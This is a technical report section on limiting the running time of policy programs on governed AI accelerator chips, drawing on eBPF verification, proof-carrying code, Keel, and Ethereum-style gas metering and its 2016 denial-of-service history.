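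A server that received such a program stopped processing transactions, and restarting it didn't help, because it ran into the same program again. Sui's developers corrected the comparison within a day of the report. They also extended a safeguard that had covered only the more complicated passes. Each server now has a limited number of "ticks" for verification, every pass uses some of them, and the server refuses any program it can't verify within the limit. Operators can also temporarily switch off the publishing of new programs.

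A policy engine could use the same approach, with one budget for the entire loading procedure. To avoid hanging on the same file after a restart, it could write a note in permanent memory before it starts loading the file, and set the file aside if the note is still there at the next startup.

### Slow work after verification

Limiting only the verifier's work would not be enough, as a recent Linux bug shows. After the eBPF verifier has explored a program's paths, the kernel rewrites the program, for instance to remove instructions that do nothing. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that this rewriting could take very long, and kernel developer Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi posted a patch in 2026.

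The patch describes a program of 131,072 jumps that each lead to the next instruction, followed by a valid return. The verifier finishes quickly because the program has only one path, whose length is about 13% of the million instructions it may explore. The kernel then removes the jumps one at a time. After each removal, it moves all the remaining instructions up and corrects the distances of all the jumps.

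For L useless jumps, the number of instructions moved is

(L − 1) + (L − 2) + … + 1 ≈ L²/2

which comes to about 8.6 billion here. At one nanosecond per move, this would take 8.6 seconds, plus the time to correct the jumps. A program twice as long would take four times as long. While this was going on, the kernel neither let other tasks run nor checked whether somebody had ordered it to stop, so even a forced kill had no effect until the rewriting was done.

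Dwivedi's patch makes the kernel check for a kill signal before each rewriting step and give other tasks a chance to run. Dwivedi later added more checks because one part of the kernel responds to a failed rewrite by running the program in a slower way, and could have ignored the kill signal. The patch doesn't speed up the rewriting, so rewriting time still grows with the square of the program's length.

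The kernel could avoid the quadratic growth by going through the program once to work out the new position of every instruction it keeps, then copying those instructions and correcting each jump once. Alternatively, a policy engine could accept only short programs. With at most 4,096 instructions, the old limit for eBPF, even the slow method moves only about 8.4 million instructions, which takes 8.4 ms at the same speed. Limiting program length may be safer because it also limits the delay from slow passes that nobody has found yet.

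### Sending a proof with the program

Verification takes a lot of computation, largely because the device has to search for a reason to accept the program. In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, the sender does this search and attaches a proof to the program. The device only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. This works even if the sender is untrustworthy, since a false proof should fail the check.

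Sun, in *bpf*, a series of Linux patches from November 2025, uses this method to help the eBPF verifier with safe programs it would otherwise reject. In one such program, a first step writes u bytes to an 800-byte buffer. A second step then writes up to 800 − u bytes, starting where the first one stopped. The last possible position is

u + (800 − u) = 800

so the program stays within the buffer. But the verifier records the starting position and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It concludes that the second step might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

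With Sun's patches, the verifier instead writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the write goes too far. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. For this program, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel needs to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines.

Sun reports that this made 403 of 512 previously rejected programs acceptable. The largest proofs, at about 8 MB, took up to three seconds to check.

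The kernel in Sun's system pauses verification until the solver replies. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, produces the proofs at compile time and stores them in the same file as the program. This would probably suit a chip better, because the chip wouldn't have to wait for an outside computer, and some secure data centres may not let their chips connect to one.

### Keel and its bound

A mistake in the proof checker could let unsafe programs through. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in Sun's checker while building a replacement for it. Two kinds of proof step accepted any equation without checking it. Another rule was correct for ordinary integers but not for fixed-width computer arithmetic. In signed eight-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so the rule could be used to prove a false statement.

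Because anything can be proved from one false statement, Cai and colleagues were able to build a 13-step proof that Sun's checker accepted for every formula, including obviously true ones, which cannot be refuted. They also tried forged proofs on a running kernel, which accepted them. Some of the other bugs let a malformed proof crash the checker.

Keel, the replacement, comes with proofs that it accepts only valid refutations, never misuses memory and always stops within a limit. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed all three. Before Keel reads a submitted proof, it sets one counter for work and another for memory. If the proof and the formula together have B bytes, the work counter starts at

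W = 32B + 2²⁰

and the memory counter follows a similar formula. Before each loop whose length depends on the input, each search of a table and each request for memory, Keel subtracts the cost from the appropriate counter. It rejects the proof if too little is left. The counters also made the bound easier to prove. Table searches, for instance, can become slow if an attacker chooses entries that collide, but each extra search step uses up some of the budget, so the researchers didn't have to show that collisions are rare.

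For the 852-byte proof above, the work counter starts at about 1.08 million units, not counting the formula. Cai and colleagues chose 32 units per byte because it was about three times the most any of their test proofs had needed. None of the 1,891 test proofs ran out of budget.

The theorem limits Keel to about 5.6 million basic steps per unit of work. The limit is linear, so doubling the input at most doubles the allowed steps, but the constant is very large. Even with an almost empty input, the fixed part of the budget allows 5.8 trillion steps, which would take 97 minutes at one nanosecond each. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem allows about two million times more steps per byte than any of their test proofs took, and say they chose the constants to keep the argument simple.

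Most of that constant comes from one kind of proof step, which turns arithmetic into logic circuits. It can take up to 5.4 million basic steps but counts as only one unit of work. A chip designer who needed a guarantee in milliseconds would have to count such steps as more units of work and lower the fixed part of the budget. They would also have to convert basic steps into processor cycles, as in any calculation of worst-case execution time.

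Inside the kernel, 98.6% of the proofs took 12 to 13 µs with either Keel or Sun's checker. For the rest, which were larger, the median fell from 110 µs with Sun's checker to 55 µs with Keel. In total, Keel was 1.3 times as fast, mainly because it stores each expression only once and can compare two expressions by comparing their positions. Removing the counters sped up the ten largest checks by only 2%.

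The proofs took far more work than the code. Keel has about 6,600 lines of C, while the proof of its resource limits alone has 12,863 lines of Lean. Cai and colleagues used AI tools to help write both the code and the proofs, and a chip manufacturer could probably do the same. Lean would catch any mistakes in the proofs, but it would not detect that a theorem states the wrong property.

Keel's bound applies to one run of the proof checker. It doesn't cover the verifier that produces the formulas or the rewriting passes that Dwivedi patched, which are separate code. A single program may also need many proofs. At 12 µs each, 10,000 proofs would take 0.12 seconds, so an engine would need to limit their total number and size.

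The bound also doesn't limit how long an accepted program runs. The proofs mostly show that a program stays within its memory or that it can never take a certain path, and a program can meet those conditions while looping for hours. A policy author could, in principle, attach a proof of the maximum number of passes through each loop, which the engine would use to calculate the program's maximum running time. Sun suggests something similar as future work. The sender would list all the states the program could be in at the start of each block, and the kernel would check each block once per listed state instead of following loops pass by pass.

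### Checking on the chip or elsewhere

Alternatively, the approving parties could analyse each policy on their own servers and sign it only if it met the time limit. The chip would then only need to check their signatures, which takes about a millisecond with ten parties. The analysis could run for days and use the most precise tools available.

The accelerator's owner would have to trust the approving parties to run the analysis properly, with tools that are correct for that model of chip, and to keep their signing keys safe. If k of them sign a slow rule, by mistake or on purpose, the chip will install it.

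If the chip does the verification, it can reject a slow rule even when all n parties have signed. Owners then have to trust the verifier and the hardware it runs on. They could inspect the verifier's code if it were published, but they would still need evidence that their chips run that code. A mistake in the verifier would affect every chip that uses it, and the fix would also have to go through the loading procedure.

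Proof-carrying code reduces the amount of code on the chip that the owner has to trust, but even with Keel, the kernel relies on the verifier to write the right formula. If the formula leaves out a dangerous case, a valid proof will not reveal it.

The best arrangement may be for the approving parties to do the slow, precise analysis and for the chip to recalculate a simple upper limit on running time. The chip could calculate this limit from the maximum number of passes stated for each loop, provided the language enforces those maximums. Assuming 100 cycles per instruction, calculating the limit for a 4,096-instruction program would take about 0.4 ms at 1 GHz. Because the simple limit is looser, the chip would reject some rules that the parties' better tools had shown to be fast enough.

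Owners could also repeat the off-chip analysis if the policy and the tools were public. This would warn them of a slow rule, but they could block it only if the update needed their signature or their representative's. In an agreement between rival states, each side would probably run its own analysis before signing. If the update needs both signatures, a slow rule would get through only if both analyses missed it, which could happen if both sides used the same faulty tool.

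## Gas metering and what it would mean on a chip

A policy engine can also count the work a rule does as it runs, and stop the rule at a fixed limit. This works on slow rules that every load-time analysis has missed, and it needs no proof about their loops. The best-known example is gas on Ethereum, a blockchain whose users can publish programs and pay to run them. A blockchain is a shared record maintained by many independent computers, or nodes. *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (Yang, Murray and colleagues, 2019) explains that every node by default runs each program itself, so that nobody can lie about the result. Without a limit, one endless loop could hang the whole network.

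### One program with two limits

Ethereum programs run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine, a simple imaginary computer that each node simulates. Every instruction requires a certain amount of gas. To run a program, a user sends a transaction that states the most gas it may use. Before each instruction, the machine checks whether enough gas is left. If so, it subtracts the required amount and carries on. Otherwise it stops the program and undoes all its changes.

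The program below multiplies 2 by 3 and saves the result. It comes from *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020), with a final STOP added and the current gas amounts from the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*. The last two columns show the gas left after each step with limits of 50,000 and 43,000.

| Step | Effect | Price | Limit 50,000 | Limit 43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
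| Base charge | Starts the transaction | 21,000 | 29,000 | 22,000 |
| PUSH1 2 | Puts 2 on the stack, a short-term store | 3 | 28,997 | 21,997 |
| PUSH1 3 | Puts 3 on the stack | 3 | 28,994 | 21,994 |
| MUL | Replaces both numbers with 6 | 5 | 28,989 | 21,989 |
| PUSH1 5 | Puts 5 on the stack | 3 | 28,986 | 21,986 |
| SSTORE | Saves 6 in storage location 5 | 22,100 | 6,886 | Stops, 114 short |
| STOP | Ends the program | 0 | 6,886 | Not reached |

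SSTORE uses so much gas because every node has to keep the saved number. It takes 20,000 gas to fill an empty location, plus 2,100 for using that location for the first time in the transaction.

With the higher limit, the sender pays for 43,114 gas and gets the other 6,886 back. With the lower limit, the sender pays for all 43,000 and storage location 5 stays empty. A program can also stop deliberately with the REVERT instruction, which undoes its changes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Exceptions* notes that REVERT doesn't use up all the gas.

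Ethereum also charges for its built-in functions, the equivalent of eBPF's helpers. Recovering a signer's public key from a signature costs 3,000 gas, a thousand times as much as an addition. A policy engine could meter the rule that checks 10,000 receipts in the same way. If an ordinary instruction takes 1 ns and counts as one unit, a 0.1 ms signature check should count as 100,000 units. The meter would then count about a billion units for the whole rule, while a verifier like Linux's would count only 100,000 instructions.

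### Limits for transactions and blocks

A transaction can use at most 16,777,216 gas (2²⁴), a cap that Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed in *EIP-7825*. The shortest endless loop costs 11 gas per pass, so it would stop after about 1.5 million passes. The cap also limits memory. A program that uses w words of 32 bytes pays

3w + w²/512

for them. One megabyte costs about 2.2 million gas and four megabytes cost 34 million, which is more than any transaction can spend.

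Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, one every 12 seconds. The gas limit for a whole block has been 60 million since November 2025, when validators, the nodes that propose and approve blocks, raised it from 45 million (The Block, 2025, *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*). *Protocol Cluster Updates* (Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik, 2026) gives 200 million as the target after Glamsterdam, the next major upgrade. But developers postponed a test of that limit in October, and the upgrade has no date yet for the main network (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*).

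Before the cap, a single transaction could take up an entire block. *Capping Transaction Gas* examined 252 million transactions from a six-month period and found that a cap would mostly affect a small number of sophisticated users. A chip manufacturer could similarly choose a budget for policy checks by running proposed rules on recorded workloads and setting the limit above what nearly all honest use requires.

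### Where the counting happens

An interpreter, which executes a program one instruction at a time, can meter each instruction separately. This is simple and exact, but the metering may take longer than a fast instruction such as an addition.

Charging once for each block of instructions that always run together is faster. In the example, the machine could charge 14 gas for the first four instructions in one step. SSTORE needs a separate charge because the gas it uses depends on what the storage location contains. Charging in advance can stop a program a few instructions early, when it still has enough gas to run part of the block. This makes no difference if the machine undoes the program's changes anyway.

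Many systems compile programs to machine code before running them, and the compiler inserts the code that deducts units. Wasmtime, which calls its units fuel, does this for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. The software running the program might provide 10,000 units and set Wasmtime to end or pause the program when they run out. Pausing could suit a long policy check, because the engine could handle urgent checks before continuing.

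On a chip, a policy's author must not be able to leave out the metering code. The chip could insert this code while loading the policy, or reject any policy that has a loop without it. Either step adds work during loading and needs its own limit.

### What metering costs

In 2022, the developer Pepyakin found that fuel metering made a set of small Wasmtime benchmarks 24–34% slower. Counting fuel without checking the limit still made them 10–25% slower. Another developer attributed most of the overhead to reading the fuel counter from memory and writing it back, so Pepyakin built a prototype that kept the counter in a processor register. The overhead fell to about 5%, excluding limit checks, which Pepyakin proposed to do by interrupting the program at intervals.

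A program can then run past its limit until the next check, so if the engine checks every 10 µs, a program might run up to 10 µs too long. The outcome can still be the same on every machine, provided the engine discards the result of any program that exceeded its limit, even if it finished before the next check. Pepyakin (2022), in *Can async traps subsume epoch-interruptions?*, says this preserves determinism if the user accepts some concessions.

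Two blockchain tests give similar figures. One, shown on the benchmarking service CodSpeed, is of a compiled Ethereum program that calculates factorials. The other, in *Announcing PolkaVM*, is of a virtual machine for the Polkadot network.

| Test | Without metering | With metering | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime fuel, small benchmarks | – | – | 24–34% |
| Wasmtime prototype, counter in a register, no limit checks | – | – | About 5% |
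| Compiled factorial program, simulated processor | 19.4 µs | 21.9 µs | 13% |
| PolkaVM, "pinky" benchmark, asynchronous metering | 3.49 ms | 3.97 ms | 14% |

These are small tests on general-purpose processors, so they are only a rough guide for a policy engine. Even the highest figure would lengthen a 1 ms check to 1.34 ms, which is acceptable at a checkpoint. The overhead could also be much lower. Counters in the Keel proof checker slowed its largest checks by only about 2%. A dedicated core could count instructions in hardware as they run, with almost no delay.

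Some rules don't need a meter. The `check_transfer` rule takes at most 2,360 cycles, so it can never exceed a 10 µs budget at 1 GHz. Metering is more useful when a rule's maximum running time is far above its usual running time. Suppose a rule allows up to 10,000 receipts but normally checks 100, so it usually takes 10 ms but can take up to one second. An engine with a 50 ms budget would have to reject this rule if it relied on load-time analysis alone. With a meter, it could accept the rule and stop the rare evaluation that runs over budget, though that evaluation would return no verdict.

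### Separate budgets for separate resources

Solana, another blockchain, calls its units compute units and allows up to 1.4 million per transaction. An ordinary instruction uses one unit, while recovering a public key from a signature uses 25,000, so a transaction can do at most 56 recoveries. Developers compile Solana programs to a variant of eBPF. Unlike Linux, Solana doesn't need to follow every path through a program to make sure it ends. A program with an endless loop can load, and the meter stops it when the transaction runs out of units.

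Cardano, a third blockchain, has separate budgets for processor time and memory. It measures processor time in steps of roughly a picosecond on a reference machine, so ten billion steps correspond to about 10 ms. Each transaction sets limits on how much of each resource its scripts may use, and a script fails if it exceeds either limit.

Separate budgets allow tighter limits than a single total. Suppose a chip policy may need a million processor cycles and a million bytes from the accelerator's memory. If each cycle and each byte uses one unit, the policy needs a total budget of two million units, which would also allow two million cycles of calculation or nearly two million bytes of reading. With separate budgets, the engine can limit each resource to one million.

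Polkadot also tracks computing time separately from the size of the proof data that a transaction requires. Ethereum plans to meter newly stored data separately in Glamsterdam. EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Execution (ACDE) Call #235* reports that this change broke about 30% of tests and made it harder to trigger an out-of-gas error on purpose. Developers postponed the October test to investigate the change. *Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling* warns that it could also waste capacity if users' demand doesn't match the split between the two budgets. When the budget for new data runs out, a block may have plenty of computing capacity left that nobody can use.

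A policy engine would have fewer problems of this kind because it doesn't need to use up its budgets. It could start with one budget for processor time and another for memory traffic, each based on what the workload can tolerate.

### A limit without a price

On Ethereum, gas stops programs that run too long and makes senders pay for the work they cause. The fee is the gas used multiplied by a price per unit, and senders pay it even if their program fails.

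The price also discourages people from flooding the network with programs that stay within their limits. Part of the price per unit, the base fee, rises by up to 12.5% after each block that uses more than half the block limit. According to *Gas and fees*, consecutive full blocks would raise it from 0.1 gwei (a billionth of Ethereum's currency unit) to more than 10,000 gwei by the hundredth block, which takes about 20 minutes at 12 seconds per block.

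On a chip, the limit would work in much the same way, but the price would work differently. A rule's author normally pays nothing when the rule runs, while the accelerator's owner loses computing time, so nothing would discourage an author from writing a rule that uses its full budget on every evaluation. The manufacturer and the authorised parties would therefore have to decide in advance how much time policies may take.

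One way to set the gas limit for a check is to start from the delay that owners will accept. For the 8.4-second training step on Amazon's workload, a 1% allowance gives 84 ms per step. If each accelerator waits for 100 checks per step, one after another, each check can take 0.84 ms. At 1 GHz and one unit of gas per cycle, that is 840,000 units. The engine also needs a total limit for each training step, because a thousand checks that each stay within their own limit could take ten times the allowance. Ethereum needs a block limit as well as a transaction cap for much the same reason.

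If a workload owner's inputs make a check slow, the operator of shared hardware could subtract the checking time from that customer's allotted accelerator time, so that nobody else loses any. Charging rule authors for checking time would be harder. The parties could give each author a yearly quota, though an author who wants to sabotage the chips might use it all up on purpose.

Solana relies less on price than Ethereum does. Its basic fee depends on the number of signatures, not the compute units used. Senders who want priority pay an extra fee based on the units they request, which gives them a reason not to request too many. On a chip, there is no such incentive unless the parties create one.

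The gas charged for each operation also changes, which can break programs that assumed the old amounts. Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade will increase the charge for creating and accessing stored data. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) replayed past transactions with the new charges. Most gave identical results, but some ran out of gas and needed a higher limit. A few failed even with a much higher limit, typically because one program passed another a fixed amount of gas, such as 2,300. A manufacturer that changed the charges on a chip would need to run a similar test on every installed policy.

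### When every machine needs the same count

Ethereum's nodes have to agree on which programs ran out of gas. Under a time limit, a slow node could stop a program that a fast node completed, leaving the two with different records of who owns what. Each instruction therefore uses a fixed amount of gas, regardless of how long it takes on a particular machine. Yang and colleagues report that the designers originally aimed for about one microsecond per unit of gas. At that speed, a full block of 60 million gas would take a minute to run, five times the interval between blocks, so today's nodes have to be much faster.

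When several guarantee processors run the same rule to reach a joint decision, such as whether to form a cluster, they need to get the same result. If the rule runs out of budget on one and returns "allow" on another, they can't agree without a further procedure. A chip that only decides whether its own accelerator may continue doesn't need to match other chips' results.

A deterministic meter also helps an inspector audit past verdicts. Suppose a chip reported that a rule had run out of budget, and the inspector repeats the check on another machine. The rule should stop at the same instruction. If the chip had used a timer instead, the rule might finish on the second machine, and the inspector couldn't tell whether the chip had been busy or had given a false report. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes this difference between fuel, which is deterministic, and its faster, time-based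 alternative.

Running the same rule again gives the same count only if other conditions also match. Crabbox, a software project that uses Wasmtime fuel, lists what has to stay the same, including the program, the Wasmtime version, the meter's settings, the input files, the clock and any random numbers. The processor model and its workload can differ. For each verdict that might later be disputed, a chip would have to record the equivalent information: the versions of the policy and the price list, the budget, and everything the rule read.

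Storing a rule's inputs can take up a lot of space. If a rule reads 10 MB from the accelerator's memory every hour, its inputs take up 240 MB a day per chip, or 24 TB a day for 100,000 chips. The chip could store only a hash of the data if the owner keeps the data. The inspector could then detect any changes to the data but would depend on the owner to produce the original.

A deterministic count doesn't by itself limit the time. If the slowest instruction takes at most τ per unit charged, a budget of G units guarantees only

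T ≤ G × τ

A rule with a budget of a million units takes at most 1 ms if each unit takes 1 ns. If some instruction takes 100 ns per unit because its data isn't in the cache, the guaranteed limit rises to 100 ms. Polkadot's developers try to account for this by measuring an instruction that causes two cache misses and scaling their gas to that worst case, as Parity's *revive* describes. Assigning too few units to even one instruction weakens the guarantee, and attackers have exploited such errors on Ethereum.

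### Undoing a policy that runs out

Ethereum can stop a program halfway because it keeps a copy of the earlier state. If the program runs out of gas, each node restores that copy, and the fee is the only lasting effect.

For a policy that only reads data and returns a verdict, this is easy because the engine only has to clear the policy's working memory and record that there was no verdict. Cardano's scripts similarly accept or reject a transaction but change nothing themselves. A sender whose script fails can still lose a deposit, which pays for the nodes' work.

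Stopping a policy that exceeds its budget is harder if the policy changes stored data, such as the tally of operations. The engine could write the changes to a temporary list and apply them only once the policy has returned a verdict within its budget. The list needs a maximum length, and the engine has to set aside time to apply it. The engine should also keep the old values until all the new ones are written, in case the power fails halfway.

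Undoing a policy's changes perfectly can still leave a tally wrong. Suppose a policy adds a result's operations to the tally and then runs out of budget. If the engine restores the old tally, it erases the record of work that the accelerator did. If it also lets the result through, an owner who can trigger this repeatedly could stay below the computing limit indefinitely. It would be safer to have separate, fixed hardware update the tally and let the policy only read it.

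Some effects can't be undone. Once a guarantee processor has sent a decryption key to another device, that device may already have used it to read data, and a request to delete the key would not erase that data. Policies should therefore not send keys themselves. They could return a verdict that allows the transfer, and a small fixed routine could then send the key.

That routine also needs enough budget to run after the policy has used up its own. Ethereum keeps a similar reserve when one program calls another. The caller can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so it still has some left if the other program runs out. If a policy engine held back the same share of a million-unit budget, it would have 15,625 units left to discard the unfinished changes and report that the check returned no verdict. At one unit per cycle, that is about 16 µs.

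## Denial of service through wrongly priced instructions

A gas limit protects an accelerator from long waits only if each instruction's price in gas reflects the time the instruction takes. Ethereum's designers priced some instructions far too low, and in 2016 attackers used those instructions to slow down the whole network.

### From units to seconds

The earlier limit for a budget of G units, T ≤ G × τ, depends on τ, the longest time that any instruction takes per unit charged. If instruction i has a price of g(i) units and takes t(i, s) seconds when the machine is in state s, then τ is the largest value of

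t(i, s) / g(i)

over all instructions and all states. The state covers everything that affects speed, such as what the cache contains and how busy the memory is. One bad price is enough to make this limit useless, because an attacker can write a program that does little except repeat the worst instruction.

Suppose additions take 1 ns and memory reads take 100 ns, but both cost one unit, so the price of a read is a hundred times too low. With a budget of a million units, a rule made up only of reads can take 100 ms, instead of the 1 ms that additions would take. An ordinary rule, with 1% reads and 99% additions, would take 1.99 ms. An engineer who timed only ordinary rules would conclude that a unit takes about 2 ns, and would underestimate the worst case by a factor of 50.

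If the manufacturer raises the price of a read to 100 units, no rule can run for more than 1 ms. But the ordinary rule now needs 1.99 million units, which exceeds its budget. At 1,000 units per read, the time limit would still hold, but a rule could do only 1,000 reads, which take a tenth of the available time. Setting the price too high wastes part of the budget, but that is a much smaller problem than a time limit that doesn't hold.

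In the earlier training example, where 100 checks took 1% of each step, a hundredfold pricing error could make the checks take as long as the step.

### The attacks of 2016

Ethereum's EXTCODESIZE instruction returns the length of another program's code. It used to cost 20 gas, although a node often had to fetch the code from disk. On 22 September 2016, Wilcke (2016) warned in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* that attackers were using the instruction about 50,000 times per block. Those calls cost a million gas in total, which should have taken about a second to process at the designers' target of one microsecond per unit of gas. Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that the blocks took up to 20 to 60 seconds to check, or up to 20 to 60 microseconds per unit. He suspected that the instruction was especially slow because the programs it looked up were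 about 18 KB long.

During the attack, the network produced new blocks at a third to a half of its usual rate. It never stopped completely, and the nodes continued to agree on the record.

The first response was to lower G. Buterin asked miners, who produced the blocks at the time, to cut the block gas limit by about a factor of three, to 1.5 million, and asked all users to give their nodes a larger cache. Developers also worked on software that would halve a miner's target for the limit whenever a block took more than five seconds to process. Miners could lower the limit immediately, but changing a price takes longer because every node has to switch at the same block, or the nodes will disagree about which programs ran out of gas.

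Soon afterwards, attackers found that an instruction called SUICIDE cost nothing. It deleted a program and sent the program's remaining money to another address, which the node created if it didn't already exist. As Perez and Livshits describe, an attacker could create and delete a program within one transaction and add a new account each time at very little cost. The extra accounts quickly overloaded the nodes' memory. A price of zero makes τ infinite, though in practice each deletion also needed other instructions that cost gas.

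The Ethereum Foundation (2016) recommended an even lower limit of 500,000 gas as a stopgap and announced two upgrades. The first raised the price of EXTCODESIZE to 700 gas and that of SUICIDE from zero to 5,000, with a further charge for creating an account. At 700 gas each, 50,000 look-ups would need 35 million gas, several times a block's capacity. The second upgrade removed the empty accounts already created, since correcting the price did not remove them. A chip whose policies can write to permanent storage would have the same problem, so it would need a cap on stored data as well as a price for writing it.

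A third weakness was charging a fixed price for work that grows with the size of its input. Calling a program cost the same amount of gas whatever its length, but the node had to read and prepare all of the program's code. An attacker could therefore create one very long program and call it many times. *EIP-170* (Buterin, 2016) proposed keeping the price fixed and limiting programs to 24,576 bytes, so that the price could cover the worst case.

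### Measured time per unit of gas

The 2016 upgrade corrected the prices that attackers had used, but others were still wrong. To measure the errors, Yang and colleagues replayed more than two million later blocks on two machines, a large server with a fast disk and an ordinary desktop computer. They divided the time each instruction took by its price. The table shows some of the results in nanoseconds per unit of gas, where the original target was 1,000.

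| Instruction | Server, mean | Server, median | Desktop, mean | Desktop, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCKHASH (fingerprint of a recent block) | 34,343 | 110 | 35,156 | 117 |
| BALANCE (money in an account) | 867 | 596 | 12,883 | 7,070 |
| SLOAD (read from storage) | 921 | 32 | 16,808 | 31 |
| SDIV (signed division) | 85 | 64 | 26,854 | 85 |
| MSTORE (write to working memory) | 144 | 134 | 143 | 126 |

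BLOCKHASH took about 34 times the target on average, although half of its runs took less than an eighth of the target. The slow runs occurred because the node software in the test carried out this instruction by loading and running a separate program. Other node software could avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues expected an upgrade to raise the price from 20 to 800 gas, but Perez and Livshits report that the upgrade did not include this change.

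The price of BALANCE suited the server, where nearly all its runs met the target, but not the desktop, where only about 10% did. The instruction also became slower over time because the nodes had to search a growing record of accounts.

The figure for signed division is odd, since dividing two numbers doesn't involve the disk. The instruction's mean is over 300 times its median, probably because of a few long interruptions, as the desktop was also running a web browser and other programs. Anyone who calibrates a chip will have to decide whether to count such interruptions. If they can also happen during a real policy check, the time limit has to allow for them.

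### A search for the slowest programs

An attacker doesn't choose instructions the way ordinary users do, so replaying past transactions can miss the worst cases. Perez and Livshits searched for those cases directly. They began with the same kind of measurement and found that division took about five times as long as multiplication, although both were priced at 5 gas. Over 100,000 blocks from after the 2016 upgrade, the correlation between a transaction's gas and its running time was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gas accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in running time. Its correlation with the amount of newly stored data was 0.91, so after the upgrade gas was a much better measure of storage than of time.

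They then used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to find programs that used the least gas per second:

1. Generate random programs of around 4,000 instructions, choosing slow instructions more often.
2. Run each program once and divide its gas by its running time.
3. Combine pairs of programs by cutting both at points where their stacks have the same height and exchanging the ends.
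4. Replace some instructions at random with others that have the same effect on the height of the stack.
5. Repeat with the new programs.

Matching the stack heights ensured that the new programs could run without errors. The search left out loops because repeated reads would find the data already in the cache.

Typical transactions ran at about 20 million gas per second on the test machine. The first random programs ran at only 1.25 million, and the slowest batch, in generation 243, ran at 107,000. That batch used about 9.9 million gas, close to a full block at the time, and took 93 seconds, while a new block arrived about every 13 seconds. On average, the search produced programs more than 100 times slower than typical ones. Many of their instructions were BLOCKHASH and BALANCE, even though the 2016 upgrade had raised the price of BALANCE from 20 to 400 gas.

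The programs were also slow on node software they had not been designed for. Ten million gas took about 76 seconds with geth, the most widely used program, and 47 seconds with Parity. A more powerful machine reduced Parity's time to 18 seconds, which was still too slow to keep up. Perez and Livshits estimated that an attacker could make nodes on ordinary hardware fall behind by spending about 74 cents per block. The Ethereum Foundation paid them $5,000 for reporting the problem. Geth's developers reduced its time to 3.3 seconds by improving how it looked up stored data, without changing any prices.

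Caching changed the running time abruptly. When the researchers ran a series of 14 full blocks repeatedly, each round eventually took about six seconds, because much of the data stayed in memory. With 16 blocks, the data no longer fitted, and each round took about 85 seconds, roughly 14 times as long for a seventh more work. A chip test that used slightly too little data could miss a jump like this.

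### Work that never reaches the bill

Even correct prices don't protect a system that does the work before it can charge for it. On Ethereum, senders pay only for transactions that end up in a block, but a node often has to run a transaction to find out whether it can go in one. *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum* (Yaish, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make nodes do a lot of work that nobody pays for.

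Some validators refuse to include transactions involving addresses under US sanctions, and they can detect a hidden payment to such an address only by running the program that makes it. The researchers' program first looks up which validator is running it. If that validator enforces sanctions, the program uses up a whole block's worth of gas on slow look-ups and then pays a sanctioned address. The validator has to discard the transaction and gets no fee. For all other validators, the program takes a short path that uses 23,628 gas, little more than a simple payment.

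Checking one of these transactions took a powerful computer about 0.1 seconds, or 1,972 times as long as creating it, so about 120 fill the 12 seconds between blocks. On a private test network, a single batch of 140 kept the victim from including any honest transaction in any of the test's 100 blocks. Yaish and colleagues estimated the expected cost of attacking one block at $376, assuming that 53% of validators enforce sanctions. The attacker pays about $27 to install the program and $5.30 for each transaction that other validators include. The Ethereum Foundation acknowledged the problem and paid a reward. The researchers warn that defences may reduce how many transactions the network can handle.

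A chip's policy engine charges no fees, but it could make a similar accounting mistake. Suppose it allows 84 ms of checking per training step and subtracts a check's time only when the check returns a verdict. A customer on shared hardware could submit a program for checking, withdraw it after 0.8 ms, before the verdict, and submit another. The engine would stay busy, but none of that time would be subtracted from the 84 ms. Checks that run in advance, while the accelerator is still finishing earlier work, are especially vulnerable because the customer may never launch the program.

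The engine should therefore subtract each unit as soon as a check uses it, whether or not the check finishes. It should also start counting when a request arrives. If it starts only when the rule begins, after copying the input and verifying signatures, an attacker can make it repeat that preparation without using any units.

### Ethereum's repricing from 2019 to 2026

Ethereum's record of accounts and stored data keeps growing, which slows look-ups, so prices for reading it have had to rise (Ethereum Foundation, 2021). In December 2019, an upgrade raised SLOAD from 200 to 800 gas and BALANCE from 400 to 700. In 2021, another upgrade began charging more for a transaction's first use of an account or storage location than for later uses, when the data should already be in memory. The first use of an account now costs 2,600 gas and each later use costs 100.

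Such corrections can go on for a long time. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the changes that developers are considering for the Glamsterdam upgrade. One would add a charge to EXTCODESIZE, because the instruction makes two database look-ups and its price has so far covered only one.

| Period | Gas for the first use in a transaction | Uses per million gas |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2016 | 20 | 50,000 |
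| From October 2016 | 700 | 1,429 |
| From 2021 | 2,600 | 385 |
| Glamsterdam (planned) | 3,100 | 323 |

The block gas limit has risen as well. With the planned price and the target of 200 million gas, a block could contain up to about 64,000 of these look-ups, more than in the 2016 attack. This is safe only if nodes now do them much faster than in 2016. Developers therefore have to test the price, the limit and the node software together.

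The Fusaka upgrade of December 2025 prepared for higher block limits partly by capping each transaction at 16.8 million gas. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter proposed the cap because a single transaction could otherwise fill a block, slow its verification and load nodes unevenly. The cap doesn't correct any prices. A transaction at the cap would still take more than two and a half minutes at 107,000 gas per second, the speed of the slowest programs in the 2019 tests.

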